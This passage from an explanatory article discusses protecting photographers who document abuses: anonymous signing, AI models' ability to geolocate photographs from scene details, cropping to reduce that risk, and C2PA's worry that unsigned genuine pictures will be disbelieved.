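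In one of his scenarios, a photographer wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, that she took the picture. Nobody could then force the agency to name her. But courts prefer evidence from someone who can answer questions, and the agency couldn't produce her unless she came forward with private proof she had kept that the picture was hers. These methods hide only the signer, so the coordinates need separate protection, and sensor noise in the pixels may still link the picture to others from the same camera.

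### AI models that locate photographs

Stripping metadata protects photographers less than it used to, because AI models can often work out a location from the scene. In June 2025 Bellingcat published a test of 20 models' ability to locate 25 unpublished holiday photographs. Three OpenAI models did better than Google Lens, an image search tool. An early version of *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), a study of the privacy risk, reported that OpenAI's o3 placed 60% of 50 photographs within a mile of where they were taken. Covering the most revealing features in the photographs reduced its accuracy.

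Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's probably do better on similar pictures. Neither test shows how well they would do on a picture of a shelled street in Sudan, where they may have had fewer online pictures to learn from and the buildings may look different now.

A location accurate to within a mile is still much less dangerous than one from a phone's receiver, which is often accurate to a few metres. A circle with a radius of one mile covers about eight square kilometres, which in a city may include tens of thousands of people. Removing the location data is therefore worth doing. It is most effective for close-up or indoor pictures, where the scene has few clues a model could use to locate it, and least effective for a wide view from a recognisable balcony.

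The greater change is that a local policeman or an angry neighbour, who usually had no analysts to call on, can now work out where an image was taken. Armies have long had their own analysts, and the BBC's team needed three months to investigate the Cameroon killings. A policeman or neighbour may also believe a confident wrong answer and go to the wrong house.

Photographers can reduce the danger by cropping or covering the skyline and shopfronts in the public copy, but these are the details that allowed outsiders to prove where the Cameroon video was filmed. An unaltered original, stored safely, preserves them for a court, but the public has less to check. That loss may be serious when a picture shows a killing that a government is likely to deny, and the people at risk should have a say in whether to accept it.

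### The fear that unsigned pictures will be disbelieved

All these protections leave pictures with incomplete records or none. C2PA uses the term "implied falsehood" for the danger that people may discredit genuine pictures because they have no signed record. It rates this harm as high on all five of its measures, including the effect on vulnerable groups, and rates the harm to the activist exposed by her location as less severe. It also fears a two-tier system in which audiences trust large news organisations that can afford the equipment and doubt small ones and bystanders.

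Paquin hopes platforms will one day give priority to pictures with a verified origin, as happened when the web moved from HTTP to the encrypted HTTPS. Browsers now label many HTTP pages "not secure". A similar label on unsigned pictures would count against a woman filming secretly in an occupied town, though she may have had good reason to leave out the signature. Kaye and Dixon report that an electoral researcher thought warnings about an "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust.

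Investigators and courts have shown little sign so far of rejecting pictures for this reason. Nearly all pictures online are unsigned, as were the Cameroon video and the street footage from Bucha. The appeal court in Agat's case relied on photographs without discussing their metadata. The risk is greater with the public and with automatic ranking systems, which don't check for corroboration.

C2PA's guidance asks makers not to disadvantage people who can't or choose not to use its tools, but companies can ignore it. A platform could show a signed record when a picture has one and say nothing when it doesn't. An editor with an unsigned picture from someone in danger can publish what her newsroom checked, such as the buildings, the weather and other footage of the event, and explain that she is withholding the exact location to protect the source.
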